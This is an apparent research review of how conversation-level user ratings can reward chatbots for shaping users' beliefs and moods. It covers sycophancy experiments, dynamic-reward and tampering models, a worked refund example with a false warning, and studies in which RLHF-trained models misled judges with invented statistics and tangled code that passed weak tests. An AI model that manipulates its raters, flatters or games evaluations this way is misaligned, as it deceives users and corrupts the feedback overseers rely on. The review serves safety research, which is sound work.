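The researchers measured beliefs only straight after the chat, so the study doesn't show whether the changes lasted. They cite Costello and colleagues (2024), who found that conversations with an AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Whether an effect lasts matters a great deal for whether it harms the user, but much less for the reward, because the effect only has to last until the user rates the conversation.

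A changed belief affects the reward only if it also changes the rating. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports experiments that measured both. Participants discussed their opinions with one of four versions of an assistant: objective, baseline, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. Discussions lasted only about 3.4 exchanges, yet people changed their numerical opinion in about 37 percent of them.

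The objective assistant moved people further toward disagreeing with the statement under discussion than the baseline did. The odds that they ended up less confident were also about five times as high as with the baseline, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 2 to 14. People rated the objective assistant significantly lower for respect than each of the other three versions, with an average of 3.66 against 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one.

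This fits the worry that ratings discourage an assistant from unsettling its user even when it has good reason to. But the loss of confidence may not have caused the lower rating, since people may have disliked the objective assistant's manner regardless of its effect on their opinions.

### Agreement and flattery

Agreeing with users is probably the easiest way for a chatbot to influence them, because it can both please them and strengthen their existing beliefs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers in a hypothetical chat and in a live one. In both, people who received sycophantic answers rated the answers' quality 9 percent higher and their own likelihood of using the model again for similar questions 13 percent higher.

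The shaping opening in the worked example also raised the chance of a thumbs-up by about 13 percent, so the example's made-up numbers were plausible, although a quality score is not the same as the chance of a thumbs-up.

The live experiment compared a sycophantic model with a non-sycophantic one and did not isolate the effect of the first message. The 9 percent result therefore does not show whether a compliment at the start would still raise the rating after ten turns of ordinary help. The experiments on expectations come closer to testing the argument about early shaping, because Khadpe and colleagues changed only what people read before the chat and still found a difference at the end.

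People may also rate an agreeable chatbot highly because it actually helps them more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a relevant experiment in which 500 people each had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6 percent, well above the third expected by chance, and this preference held regardless of the topic or which chatbot came first.

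People who chose the sycophantic chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In the terms of the worked example, its advantage seems to have come through m, the user's disposition, rather than q, the quality of the help. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that people reward a chatbot for how it makes them feel.

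Other experiments suggest that disagreement lowers ratings more than agreement raises them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people gave an average trust score of 5.49 to a balanced chatbot, 5.17 to one that reinforced their views and 4.56 to one that opposed them. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than each of the others, even though its users tended to praise its reasoning. Training a chatbot on such scores would clearly discourage it from opposing people, but would not clearly encourage it to flatter them.

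Too much flattery can lower ratings. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had participants rate researcher-written answers to personal and workplace conflicts at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic. Ratings rose from the critical answers to the neutral or supportive ones, then fell for the two most sycophantic levels. The fall was smaller for some conflicts in personal relationships, where people may want more support. Training on ratings like these would push a chatbot toward warm agreement but not extreme flattery.

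The drop at the top fits the fifth condition of the argument, that the user does not notice the shaping and lower the rating because of it. People do notice strong flattery. Participants in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) talked to chatbots designed to be high or low in sycophancy, and rated the first kind 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic. Few experimental effects in psychology are that large. In the trust experiment, one participant found the opposing chatbot unreliable "because it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

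Noticing flattery does not always protect the user from it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that adding a warning to a sycophantic chatbot changed how people saw it but not how much it swayed them. The researchers measured influence by asking people how sure they were of being in the right in a dispute, and whether they meant to apologise or put things right. The reward includes only what the user thinks of the chatbot, so a low rating does not show that the chatbot failed to influence her.

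## How has the argument been stated formally?

The refund example rests on one formula with invented numbers. Several groups have stated the argument in general terms. Their versions differ mainly in whether the user's state of mind affects the score she gives, her next message, or both, and in whether the system can change that state or only learn about it. These choices determine whether an incentive to shape the user can arise in the model.

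### A reward function that can change

The fullest formal statement of the argument is the *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP), which Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2024. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the model that Singh and colleagues used for telephone dialogue, has states S, actions A, transitions T and a single reward function R. A DR-MDP adds a set Θ and a separate reward function for each member, giving the tuple ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

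Each θ in Θ is a possible user state, which Carroll and colleagues call a cognitive state. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in state θ gives to action a when it leads from situation s to situation s′. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state. In the refund chat, s is the transcript, and T covers both what the customer types next and how she feels as she types it. The DR-MDP therefore represents her as part of the environment through T and as the evaluator through R_θ.

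One event can now have several scores. The customer might give the false warning −1 when she reads it and +1 once she has heard that her refund is on its way. If no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*. Someone then has to decide which evaluations count by choosing an overall score U for each complete sequence of events.

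Carroll and colleagues prove that θ can be treated as part of the ordinary state, with no need for a new formalism, once someone has chosen U. Their construction stores the whole history in the state, gives zero reward until the last step and then gives U, much like an end-of-conversation reward. But it doesn't help anyone choose U, and that choice determines whether influencing the user is rewarded.

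To define influence, they compare the system with an *inaction policy*, π_noop, which does nothing at every step. The person may still change under this policy, as people do without any chatbot. The resulting probability distribution over sequences of cognitive states is the *natural reward evolution*. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

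where H is the number of steps. An objective creates an influence incentive if this holds for *every* optimal policy, so a single optimal policy that leaves the person's natural course unchanged is enough to rule it out.

### Real-time and final reward

Two of the objectives they compare correspond to two ways of collecting ratings. Under *real-time reward*, the person judges each turn from their state at the time, so the total is the sum of R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over all t. Recommender systems trained on clicks work roughly this way, and so would a chatbot that collected a rating after every message. Under *final reward*, the person judges every turn from the state they end up in, so θ_H replaces θ_t in each term of the sum.

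A customer's rating at the end of a conversation is close to final reward. The match isn't exact, because the formula adds up a separate judgment of every turn, while a thumbs-up is a single judgment in which the peak and the end may count for more than the rest. But however she weighs the turns, she does so in the state of mind the conversation has left her in.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's scores depend on which of the two states he is in when he judges:

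| Bob's state when he judges | System does nothing | System influences him |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | +100 |

Bob starts in his natural state. Under real-time reward, a system that always does nothing earns 10 per step, or 10H over H steps. A system that always influences him earns −100 at the first step, because natural Bob is still the judge, and +100 at each later step, for a total of 100H − 200. Influencing him earns more than doing nothing once H is above about 2.2.

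| Steps | Nothing, real-time | Influence, real-time | Nothing, final | Influence, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |

From the third step on, influence therefore earns more in total than doing nothing. The first +100 only cancels the initial −100, and the second puts the total ahead. Mixing the two actions doesn't help, since the best mixed plan over three steps earns only 10.

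Under final reward, influence is advantageous from the first step. Natural Bob's −100 never enters the total, because Bob gives the score only at the end, when he has been influenced and approves of what happened. This is why Carroll and colleagues call final reward a "carte blanche" for influence. Natural Bob would have scored the three steps of influence at −300.

A critic could conclude from these numbers that the system should influence Bob, since he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes scores from different versions of Bob are on the same scale and can be added, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. A critic could also say that natural Bob should object more strongly when more steps lie ahead. Carroll and colleagues reply that influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the escalation would never end.

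Neither objection affects the incentive, because a training procedure adds up whatever scores it receives.

The same numbers fit a case where influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100, and energised Diana scores it at +100. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only the DR-MDP can favour nudging Diana but not Bob. The formalism can show that an objective rewards changing someone, but judging whether the change is manipulation requires outside information.

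### Drawing the chat as a diagram

A *causal influence diagram* shows what affects what, without the numerical scores that DR-MDPs require. Squares stand for the system's decisions, diamonds for the reward and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it decides.

In a diagram of the refund chat, squares represent the assistant's two messages (A₁ and A₂) and a diamond represents the customer's rating (R). Circles represent her state of mind after each message (θ₁ and θ₂), the reply she types between them (S) and the help she gets (Q). Solid arrows run from A₁ to θ₁ and S, because the first message affects how she feels and what she writes. Another runs from θ₁ to S, because an annoyed customer writes differently. Solid arrows also run from S and A₂ to Q, from θ₁ and A₂ to θ₂, and from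 Q and θ₂ to R. A dotted arrow from S to A₂ shows that the assistant reads her reply. No arrow runs from θ₁ to A₂, because the assistant can't see her mood.

The two paths to the same rating are A₁ → S → Q → R, which runs through the help, and A₁ → θ₁ → θ₂ → R, which runs only through the user's state of mind.

*Agent Incentives* defines the incentive on such a route by asking whether the reward would change if a different decision had affected one variable while everything else stayed the same. If the reward would change under every optimal policy, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on that variable.

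In the refund example, if the assistant can only choose between the plain opening and the shaping one, the shaping one is optimal, with a 0.85 chance of a thumbs-up. If the help stays at the level that the shaping opening produces (q = 0.7), but the customer has the disposition she would have had after the plain one (m = 0.5), her chance of pressing thumbs-up falls to 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.70. Because the chance changes, the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on her disposition. The definition covers a single decision, but choosing a whole policy can count as one.

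### Changing the judge or changing the world

Researchers who use diagrams like this one disagree about which part of the model a system changes when it shapes a user. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) place the change in the reward function. They distinguish the *intended* reward function from the *implemented* one, which produces the reward at a given time and which the system's actions can affect at later steps. Researchers use the term *feedback tampering* for a system's interference with the human feedback that trains the function.

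They illustrate the problem with a small grid in which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended reward is +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock, but the implemented function at first mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a user on the grid corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the reward for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The optimal system sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. A system has no reason to tamper if the implemented function already gives the highest reward in every situation, just as the assistant gains nothing by shaping a customer who always presses thumbs-up.

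In this model, tampering means breaking conditions under which the designer expects the reward to be right. One condition could be that the assistant never misleads the customer. The false warning would then count as tampering, while a true warning that lowered her expectations by the same amount would not. Bob's and Diana's scores don't allow this distinction. This model does, but the designer has to write the conditions in advance and make the state detailed enough to check them.

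Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, instead treat the user as part of the world that the system acts on. Their fixed reward function rewards clicks or likes. The hidden variable θᵀ represents the interests that a user's recorded behaviour doesn't reveal. They imagine two students who each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, but only the first is likely to click on an article about federal politics.

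A recommendation can change θᵀ, which affects the next click and so the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *user tampering* and classify it as tampering with transitions, because the rule that rewards clicks stays the same while the user changes.

We can treat a customer who gives a thumbs-up as the reward function, or treat her button press as an event in the world that a fixed rule turns into a reward of 1. The assistant's incentive is the same either way, but the choice affects which remedies researchers can borrow. Some of the remedies proposed by Everitt and colleagues assume that the hidden quantity behind the reward has no effect on what happens next. This is unrealistic for a recommender, and also for a chatbot, because a customer's mood affects what she types.

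Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated the problem. Their system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, choosing between left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. The researchers programmed users to become more likely to click on articles from their own side after seeing articles from the other side, up to a limit of 75 percent. They trained the system with Q-learning, which estimates the total reward each action eventually brings.

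With left-wing users, the system used about the first quarter of the session to learn their leanings. It then mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which strengthened their preference for left-wing ones, and later exploited that stronger preference. It did the same with every type of user except the centrist. The study used a simple form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, so the result confirms that the simulation contains an incentive to change users' preferences. The result is weaker evidence about commercial recommenders, which use less exact methods on real people.

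### A hidden user who never changes

Researchers who train chatbots over several turns usually start from a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden from the system. *AcCoRD* (2026), an evaluation of how assistants work with users, calls this an established approach to learning from dialogue. A user in *AcCoRD* might want to buy running shoes and prefer white ones under $80.

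Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, give the hidden part a name, the user type u. Different types reply differently and rate differently, so the user is again both environment and evaluator. But they assume that u stays fixed throughout the conversation. The assistant can only learn what it is, by updating a belief b after each reply:

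b_{t+1}(u) ∝ T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, u) × b_t(u)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". A type becomes more probable if a user of that type was likely to send the observed reply.

In a diagram of this model, arrows run from u to the replies and the rating, but no arrow runs from the assistant's messages to u. By the theorem in *Agent Incentives*, the assistant therefore has no instrumental control incentive on u, whatever numerical values the model uses. The model assumes, before any training, that the assistant cannot shape the user.

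Real customers can change despite this assumption. The false warning still raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 0.75 to 0.85. The model can represent this increase as a fixed taste for conversations that begin with a warning, because its reward, R(s_t, a_t | u), can depend on the whole transcript. Training uses the same transcripts and ratings as before, so it reinforces the warning by the same amount. An assistant that treats the customer's grateful replies as evidence about u could also conclude that she was always easy to please.

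An experiment by Wan and colleagues shows how the assumption can fail even with simulated users. One language model played a teacher, and a second played a student who preferred to learn either through stories or through hands-on activities. The researchers added a "curiosity" reward based on a third model's estimate of the student's preference. Some versions rewarded the teacher when the third model assigned more probability to the correct preference, while another rewarded it when the third model was more certain, whether or not it was right.

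A teacher can raise that certainty by asking questions or by getting the student to act like one type. In one conversation from the second version, the student loved stories and games. The teacher said it preferred hands-on learning "too" and suggested building experiments, and the student replied that it learned best by doing.

When another model judged which of two teachers adapted better to the student, the teacher rewarded for certainty beat the ordinary one in 96 percent of comparisons with hands-on students and 0.5 percent with students who liked stories. The average of about 48 percent hides this difference. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior" and recommend rewarding accuracy instead. That works in a simulation because the researchers assign each student a preference, but a deployed chatbot has no such label for its users.

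The experiment shows that a system rewarded for learning about users can get that reward by changing them. But the student did not supply the reward, so the system was not shaping its own rater, and a small language model is probably easier to sway than a person.

A model can let the user change and still leave out the assistant's influence on the user. In *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with changing preferences, the user's hidden state and reward differ from one conversation to the next. But every change comes from an event in the simulated user's life, not from the assistant. An assistant can therefore fail by relying on an old preference, but it can't succeed by creating a new one.

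### Side effects and the missing baseline

The models that let the system change the user differ on which changes count as incentivized. Suppose the shop ignores customers' ratings and rewards the assistant when the shop's accounts record a refund. The assistant learns to be brusque because this is quicker, and every optimal policy leaves customers annoyed. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this is an influence incentive, because every optimal policy changes the customer's state of mind. Under the definition in *Agent Incentives*, it isn't, because the customer's mood doesn't affect the reward.

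Carroll and colleagues deliberately include side effects. Other researchers have tried to remove only the direct incentive, assuming that accidental influence is usually milder. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this holds in many real settings. As a counterexample, they cite a simulated recommender built by Farquhar and colleagues, who had themselves proposed removing the direct incentive.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use a different criterion. A system *exploits* user tampering if it acts differently, in at least one situation, from a system that went through the same training in a world where its actions could not change users' preferences. The brusque assistant does not exploit user tampering by this criterion, because it would have been just as brusque in that world. Applying the criterion requires a second training run with users who cannot be influenced, which is only possible in simulation.

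Carroll and colleagues' definition misses a case, although they describe it as broader than the earlier ones. Suppose a customer arrives in a good mood that a rude message would spoil. The best policy is to be polite, which leaves her mood as it would have been with no assistant, so there is no influence compared with doing nothing. But there is still an instrumental control incentive, because the rating would be lower if her mood were what the rude message would have made it. The argument about end-of-conversation ratings fits the *Agent Incentives* definition better, because the argument is that the rating rewards the user's state. Carroll and colleagues' definition is more useful for finding out whether training will change people, whatever the reason.

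It also needs a baseline, and it is hard to say what doing nothing would mean in a chat. If the shop's assistant never answers, the customer gets angrier. Measured against that, any competent reply influences her, even if it only tells her truthfully that the refund is coming. If the baseline is a plain, polite assistant, someone has to decide what counts as plain. In one of their examples, Carroll and colleagues had to choose what a recommender shows by default, and they call their choice somewhat arbitrary.

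They concede that the inaction policy is hard to define in practice, but argue that it still helps in analysing systems theoretically and that other researchers have found ways to approximate it. Where it is especially hard to define, they say, designers should be more cautious about influence. This is a reasonable defence of the definition as a tool for analysis, but it doesn't give a chatbot developer a baseline to measure against. The instrumental control incentive avoids the difficulty by comparing the chosen message with other messages the assistant could have sent, as the refund example did when it compared the false warning with a plain request for the order number.

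## How does this differ from feedback on single responses?

The formal models also cover a conversation in which the assistant sends one message and the user rates it. That message can earn a high rating by solving her problem or by changing how she judges the answer as she reads, but it cannot change the state of mind in which she started reading. When a rating covers a whole conversation, the assistant's earlier messages have helped produce the state of mind in which she reads the later ones, and training reinforces the earlier messages for that effect.

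### Persuasion within one message

Carroll and colleagues classify standard RLHF under two of their objectives. It resembles *myopic reward* because training counts only the present response, and it resembles *final reward* because the rater judges the response after reading it. By then the response may have persuaded the rater, so training can favour flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out inconvenient facts, even when only the reward for the present message counts.

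Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect when nobody intends it. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write programs.

For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments. The other learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare answers from two models and pick the better one. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

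The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the models' outputs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The judges did not know whether an output came from before or after the training, and they earned more for correct decisions. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted as correct.

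| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of people's judgments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. The model trained to answer questions invented statistics that judges found convincing, picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and argued more consistently than before. The model trained to write code produced tangled programs with fewer helper functions. Judges could not follow them, so they relied on their own tests, which incorrect programs often passed.

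The judges used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained one's, so carelessness does not explain the result. Models trained directly on correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the cause. The experiment covered only two tasks and two small models, with judges in a hurry, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. But none of the judges had talked with the model, so a system can learn to change a rater's beliefs without a prior conversation.

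### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Agreeing with the user is another way to win a good rating with one message. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training on people's preferences makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. For a given prompt,

change in agreement = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Here g is 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 otherwise, r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β measures how strongly training favors high scores. Z is the average of e^(βr), and both this average and the covariance are taken over the starting model's answers. The expression has the same form as the Price equation for the spread of a trait. When β is small, its sign depends on whether answers that endorse the false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it.

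Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief in 30 percent of its answers. Agreeing answers score 1 and correcting answers score 0. With β = 1, training raises the share of agreeing answers to about 54 percent. If the starting model agreed in only 1 percent of answers, the share would rise to less than 3 percent. Training has a smaller effect in the second case because the model starts with few agreeing answers to reinforce.

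The score gap comes from the raters, but it may not favour agreement even if raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. In the common Bradley–Terry reward model, the gap depends on the average *log-odds* of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one, where log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of winning and losing. Suppose agreeing answers win 60 percent of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where the agreement is absurd. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model would slightly favour correction.

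Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 answers to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers to those prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic. On the remaining prompts, the same procedure made the result less sycophantic.

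Preference training can therefore push in either direction. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), which plays down the role of such training, examined SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The study measured whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and flattered people who asked for advice.

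Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example conversations. The models' sycophancy scores at that point were at least 92 percent of those after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning came from a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for preference training.

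Yang and colleagues also looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. The four datasets that activated it most all came from supervised fine-tuning, which also had 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. Still, in all three model families, the answers raters preferred activated it more than the ones they rejected, as expected from the argument about biased raters.

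Other models that had been through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so some of the early sycophancy could come from those models' raters. A preliminary check did not support this, since a dataset of human preferences activated the direction less than either stage's data did. However, the researchers could not trace the histories of the models that wrote the data.

Neither study settles whether it matters that the rater and the user are the same person, but Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it does. A user with a mistaken belief may state it in a prompt and then prefer the answer that repeats it, whereas a separate rater might not share the belief. They call labelling by the person who wrote the prompt *author-coupled*, and it can occur with a single response.

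*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compares preferred and rejected answers in three datasets: Chatbot Arena, the Anthropic crowdworkers' choices, and Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. Among all the prompts in which the user made a claim, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by 10.6 percentage points for the crowdworkers, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment.

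When the user's moral claim was invalid, the margin differed between datasets. It was 23.4 points among Chatbot Arena's visitors, who judge answers to their own prompts, 3.4 among the crowdworkers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The large margin for real users fits the conjecture, but this is not a clean test because the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters.

### What a reward for the whole conversation adds

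Making the user the rater and extending the reward over the whole conversation are separate changes. A model trained on single responses can take part in long conversations because its prompt includes the earlier messages. It can learn to answer an angry customer differently from a calm one. But training never rewards or penalizes the model for calming or angering the customer, because it treats their messages as fixed inputs.

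In the refund chat, single-response training would reinforce only the message with the good news that the money will arrive in five days. Rewarding the whole conversation also reinforces the false warning that made the user so glad to hear that news.

The assistant can also manage expectations in milder ways. It might tell a user that fixing her spreadsheet will take ten messages, then finish in four. This is hard to do in a single message, because the pessimistic estimate and the better result would have to arrive together. A reward that covers several messages also makes it worthwhile to send one that the user dislikes, which can be good for her. For example, a student may be annoyed for five minutes when a tutor refuses to give him the answer, but grateful by the end.

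Rewarding an assistant over a longer span also encourages it to find out what kind of person the user is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of users enjoy flattery and half dislike it. Those who enjoy it give a thumbs-up to 90 percent of flattering answers, those who dislike it to 40 percent, and both groups to 70 percent of plain answers. An assistant that cannot tell the groups apart does better with plain answers, which get a thumbs-up 70 percent of the time, against 65 percent for flattery. If a friendly question at the start reveals which group a user belongs to, the assistant can flatter only those who like it and get a thumbs-up 80 percent of the time.

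Single-response training can teach a model to use such a clue when it is already in the conversation, but the model learns to ask for one only if its question gets credit for the reward that comes later.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree more with a user when given information about her. They gave 14 models messages from invented users that invited unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

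Long conversations containing personal material but no profile raised the rate by about 2 points, while an equally long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered it. The researchers wrote these conversations in advance and did not reward any model for drawing out the details. The experiment therefore measures how much a model's answers depend on knowing the user, not whether training teaches a model to seek that knowledge.

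### Three effects of a longer horizon

Before 2024, researchers disagreed about whether shorter or longer horizons are safer. Some advised keeping systems short-sighted so that they have no reason to influence people. Others described influence that is rewarded immediately, or that a longer horizon would discourage. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of lengthening the horizon: more kinds of influence become possible, more of them become worthwhile for the system, and long-term damage starts to reduce its reward.

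One of their examples shows all three. A system earns 1 point per step if it leaves a person alone. Changing the person takes two steps, and the system loses 10 points at each. The changed person then awards 9 points at the next step, 8 at the one after, and one point less at each further step. The horizon includes the present step, so the shortest horizon is one step.

| Horizon in steps | Total if the system leaves the person alone | Total if it influences the person |
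|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 25 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change the person. With two to five steps it can, but it doesn't have time to make up the reward it loses by doing so. With 6 to 15 steps, influencing the person yields more reward than leaving them alone. From 16 steps on, the person's growing dissatisfaction outweighs the gains, and leaving them alone is best again. A developer who tested this system at five steps would miss the incentive to influence people that releasing it at ten would create.

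The second effect has a general proof for *two-reward* DR-MDPs, in which a person has only two possible user states, natural (θ_N) and influenced (θ_I). The person starts in θ_N in situation s₀ and moves to θ_I only if the system takes a particular influence action in a situation it can reach. The person never moves back, and nothing happens by chance.

Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s and user state θ, when the person scores each step from their state at the time. Let s′ be the situation just after the influence action, and let Π_N be the set of policies that never influence the person. Carroll and colleagues prove that if some policy π satisfies

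r̄(π, s′, θ_I) − max_{π_N ∈ Π_N} r̄(π_N, s₀, θ_N) > ε

for a positive number ε, then with a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises total real-time reward influences the person. In words, if the influenced person would give higher scores on average than the natural person could ever be brought to give, a system that looks far enough ahead will influence them.

The system gives up reward once to make the change but gains reward at every later step. If it gives up C in total and then gains D per step, the gains make up for the loss after C/D further steps. For Bob and the conspiracy theories, C/D is 110/90, or about 1.2, which is why influencing him overtook doing nothing at the third step. Bob doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is the same.

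When the reward comes only at the end of the conversation, and only from the person who was influenced, influencing her can raise the reward from the first step. The theorem isn't needed for that case. It matters for the natural alternative, where the user rates every message as it arrives. Those ratings record her early objections, but over enough messages her later approval can outweigh them.

The proof does not establish how many messages are enough, and a ten-message chat may be too short. It also assumes that people never change back, which strengthens the incentive to change their standards. If a user's old standards return by the next morning, the system has to repeat the work of changing them.

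The third effect can remove a recommender's incentive to show clickbait, which gains a click now but loses the user's trust later. Suppose a good article earns 5 points each time, while clickbait earns 8 points once and reduces what every later article earns to 2. A system that counts only one step chooses clickbait, for 8 points instead of 5. Over three steps, starting with clickbait earns 12 points and showing only good articles earns 15, so a system that counts all three steps has a reason not to start with clickbait.

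Optimizing reward over several steps doesn't discourage clickbait in the last step. The best plan over three steps is two good articles followed by clickbait, for 18 points, because there is no later reward for the clickbait to reduce. A system that knows when an interaction will end can still mislead the user in the last step without losing later reward, and a chatbot can do the same in its final message.

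According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and its test succeeded. They warn that a horizon long enough to reveal the harm of clickbait might also let a recommender learn how to make people addicted, which takes more steps, so the best horizon for one kind of influence can be wrong for another.

### Why one turn is not a full safeguard

Rewarding each message separately removes the direct incentive to influence users so that they rate later messages more highly. A single message can still influence the user who rates it, as the clickbait example and the persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment show. The system can also change the users it interacts with later, even though the reward for each message does not include their future ratings.

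Krueger and colleagues call this *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that a learning system's own behaviour changes the data it will learn from. A news recommender can drive some users away or change what the remaining users want to read. The shift can be good, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crash it predicted. It becomes a problem when a system raises its score by changing people instead of serving them better.

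To study this, they simulated a recommender that predicts which type of article each user will click. By design, showing users an article on a topic increased their interest in that topic, and users came back more often when the top article interested them. Some recommenders were trained in the ordinary way, and others were also trained with the outer loop from the prisoner's dilemma experiment, which here selected for accuracy.

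Both kinds of recommender changed their users. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually narrowed to a single type of user. The outer loop improved accuracy, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and it increased the total change in interests. It caused extra change only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit the chance to change users. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people, so it is evidence about how selection affects that change, but not about how changeable real readers are.

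In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the loop led learners to cooperate even though their own training counted only the immediate reward. One explanation is that the loop evaluated them over several steps. But some learners cooperated even when the loop evaluated them after every step, so Krueger and colleagues looked for a second cause.

They found one in how a learner estimates the value of its actions. In their game, defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the same turn, but either action earns a full point more if the learner cooperated on the previous turn. A learner that usually repeats itself mostly sees cooperation follow cooperation, which earns 0, and defection follow defection, which earns −½. If it averages the rewards for each action without accounting for its previous action, cooperation can look as good as defection or better. With no outer loop and no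 credit for future rewards, a standard learning method made this mistake in three of five runs and kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

Training a chatbot on separate ratings of each message could favour flattery if developers pool the ratings by style. Suppose a compliment slightly lowers the rating of the message that contains it but puts the user in a better mood for the next one. If the chatbot flatters throughout some conversations and not at all in others, most of its compliments will reach users whom earlier compliments have already put in a good mood, so those messages will be rated highly. A developer who pools the ratings by style would wrongly conclude that a compliment raises the rating of its own message, and would train the chatbot to flatter more.

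Asking a user to choose between two replies at the same point in a conversation avoids this error, because she judges both in the same mood. Whether she gives a single reply a thumbs-up depends partly on how earlier replies left her feeling, even if the training procedure gives those replies no credit.

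## Does the reward depend on the transcript or on the rater's state of mind?

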